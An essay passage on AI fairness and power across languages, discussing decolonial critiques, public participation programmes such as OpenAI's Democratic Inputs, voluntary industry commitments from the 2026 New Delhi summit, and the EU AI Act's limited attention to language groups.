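Sharing benefits more equally can leave the same people in charge. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) compares technology companies to the metropoles of colonial empires, the centres of power that set terms for their colonies. One example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection laws were weaker there, and intended to use them later in Britain and the United States. Another is the labelling of training data, which companies often send to former colonies where pay is low and workers have little protection.

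In both examples, people in poorer countries were included in AI development, but on bad terms. Better language support could also include people on bad terms. A model that understands a minority language as well as English can help its speakers fill in a form, but also help a hostile government read all their messages cheaply. Poor language technology may have accidentally protected some communities. Better language support would count as progress on the global utility index and the Gini coefficient whichever way the model was used.

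Some communities may not want the technology at all, and measures of benefit don't capture that preference. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) argue in *Desired behaviors* that the ethics of alignment weakens people's ability to make political decisions about how to live with AI, because it concentrates on how to control models. For example, a school board that asks how well an assistant handles the local dialect may never discuss whether it wants one in the classroom.

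Countries have sometimes refused terms that others wrote. India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign the Osaka Track, a 2019 declaration on data flows, because they didn't think it reflected their concerns. But Mohamed and colleagues warn that dividing the world into centre and edge can oversimplify, and that critics can end up speaking for people they haven't asked. India, for example, has its own AI companies and hosted a global summit in 2026, yet many speakers of its smaller languages have as little say in decisions made in New Delhi as in those made in California.

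The best reply to the objection is that millions of people already use these systems. Someone in Lagos who gets dangerous medical advice in Yoruba has a claim to a safer answer now, whoever owns the company, and leaving the Yoruba answers as they are wouldn't give that person more power. This reply justifies improving a service for people who have chosen to use it, but not pushing it on a community that has declined it or collecting a community's stories and recordings without consent. Mohamed and colleagues want developers to design technology together with the people who will live with it, not to withhold it.

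### Who took part, and what changed

Attempts to involve the public have given people very different amounts of influence. The PRISM dataset, which Choi and colleagues used to train reward models, contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, a much more varied group than the usual pool of raters. But participants needed enough English to take part, and they supplied data for researchers rather than deciding how any company's assistant would behave.

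OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme came closer to giving the public a say. In 2023, the company gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for people to shape how AI behaves. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the teams' reports and questioned members of several teams. OpenAI had asked for methods that could work online with at least 500 people. Most teams had a representative sample vote on short statements, then looked for agreement.

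This design favours large groups. In a representative sample of 500, a language community that makes up 1 per cent of the population has about five members, too few to win a vote. Only one of the ten teams, Inclusive AI, specifically sought out people such samples tend to neglect, namely disabled people in the United States and people from the Global South. It found that satisfaction with the process differed between participants who already trusted AI and those who didn't. OpenAI noted that people who were anxious about AI seemed less willing to join in, so such exercises may include too few of the people most likely to object.

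It is hard to find anything that changed for users as a result. OpenAI invited some of the teams to work with it, but by May 2025 Moats and Ganguly had not seen a clear account of how it would use public input. Many teams felt that the company wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected it already had a plan. The exercises were pilots, and OpenAI had said they weren't binding. Marci Harris of the civic technology group Popvox called such exercises "market research". On Gabriel's account, voting makes principles legitimate because people have endorsed them, but it can't do this if nobody adopts those principles.

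Another of the ten projects, Ubuntu-AI, went further towards sharing power. Its team planned an image generator for African artists who agreed to let it learn from their work. The system would trace each new image back to the artists whose work it drew on, so that they could be credited and paid. Moats and Ganguly note that this was the only team to work out how an affected community could have some ownership of what a model produced.

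The researchers also ran their own small session with teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. They expected the teachers to object to Western examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox. The teachers didn't mind the fox, and they laughed when ChatGPT replaced it with a sentence about Durga Puja, a local festival. One teacher worried instead that if teachers across the country used the same tool, the quizzes would become alike and pupils could predict the questions.

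The researchers found this informal group through personal contacts, so it isn't evidence of what Indian teachers in general think. But it shows how a test designed without users can measure the wrong thing. Scoring ChatGPT on the cultural fit of its examples would have missed the teacher's concern, and so would a vote on statements that other people had written in advance.

### Promises and legal duties

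Companies that don't share decisions could at least report how well they serve different groups. *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, summarises the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which AI companies made at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, and to improve how they test their systems across languages, cultures and local contexts. The signatories include leading international developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam and Soket, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

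Bhatia and colleagues call the promise on multilingual testing clear, but it isn't binding. The Asia Group's summary says the usage findings are due by the next AI summit but mentions no deadline for the language tests. The group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which is also voluntary. A company could keep the promise by adding a few widely spoken languages to a translated exam, without testing safety or asking speakers what they need.

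The usage findings may be just as important for judging fairness, because outsiders seldom know how many people use an assistant in each language. However, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* reports that their stated purpose is to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, so the aggregated figures might not be broken down by language.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it contains little about how well AI systems work in different languages. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, require training and test data that are sufficiently representative of the people concerned and suited to the place of use. The instructions for these systems must also state, where appropriate, how well the systems perform for particular groups. A company selling a hiring tool in Finland might therefore have to show that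 the tool works in Finnish, although these provisions don't name language groups.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models address the problem less directly. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Neither duty requires a score for each language, so a developer could comply in full without publishing how its assistant performs in Maltese, an official language of the EU. The Act regulates AI sold or used in the EU, so Yoruba speakers in Lagos would benefit only if a company chose to extend its European tests to them.

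People who get bad service in a smaller language also have few ways to hold anyone to account. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models*, identify this as one of three main problems in governing multilingual models, along with unequal data and global systems that don't fit local norms. If a published table of scores shows that an assistant is worse in Odia than in Hindi, the table still doesn't give Odia speakers anyone to complain to or oblige the company to answer.
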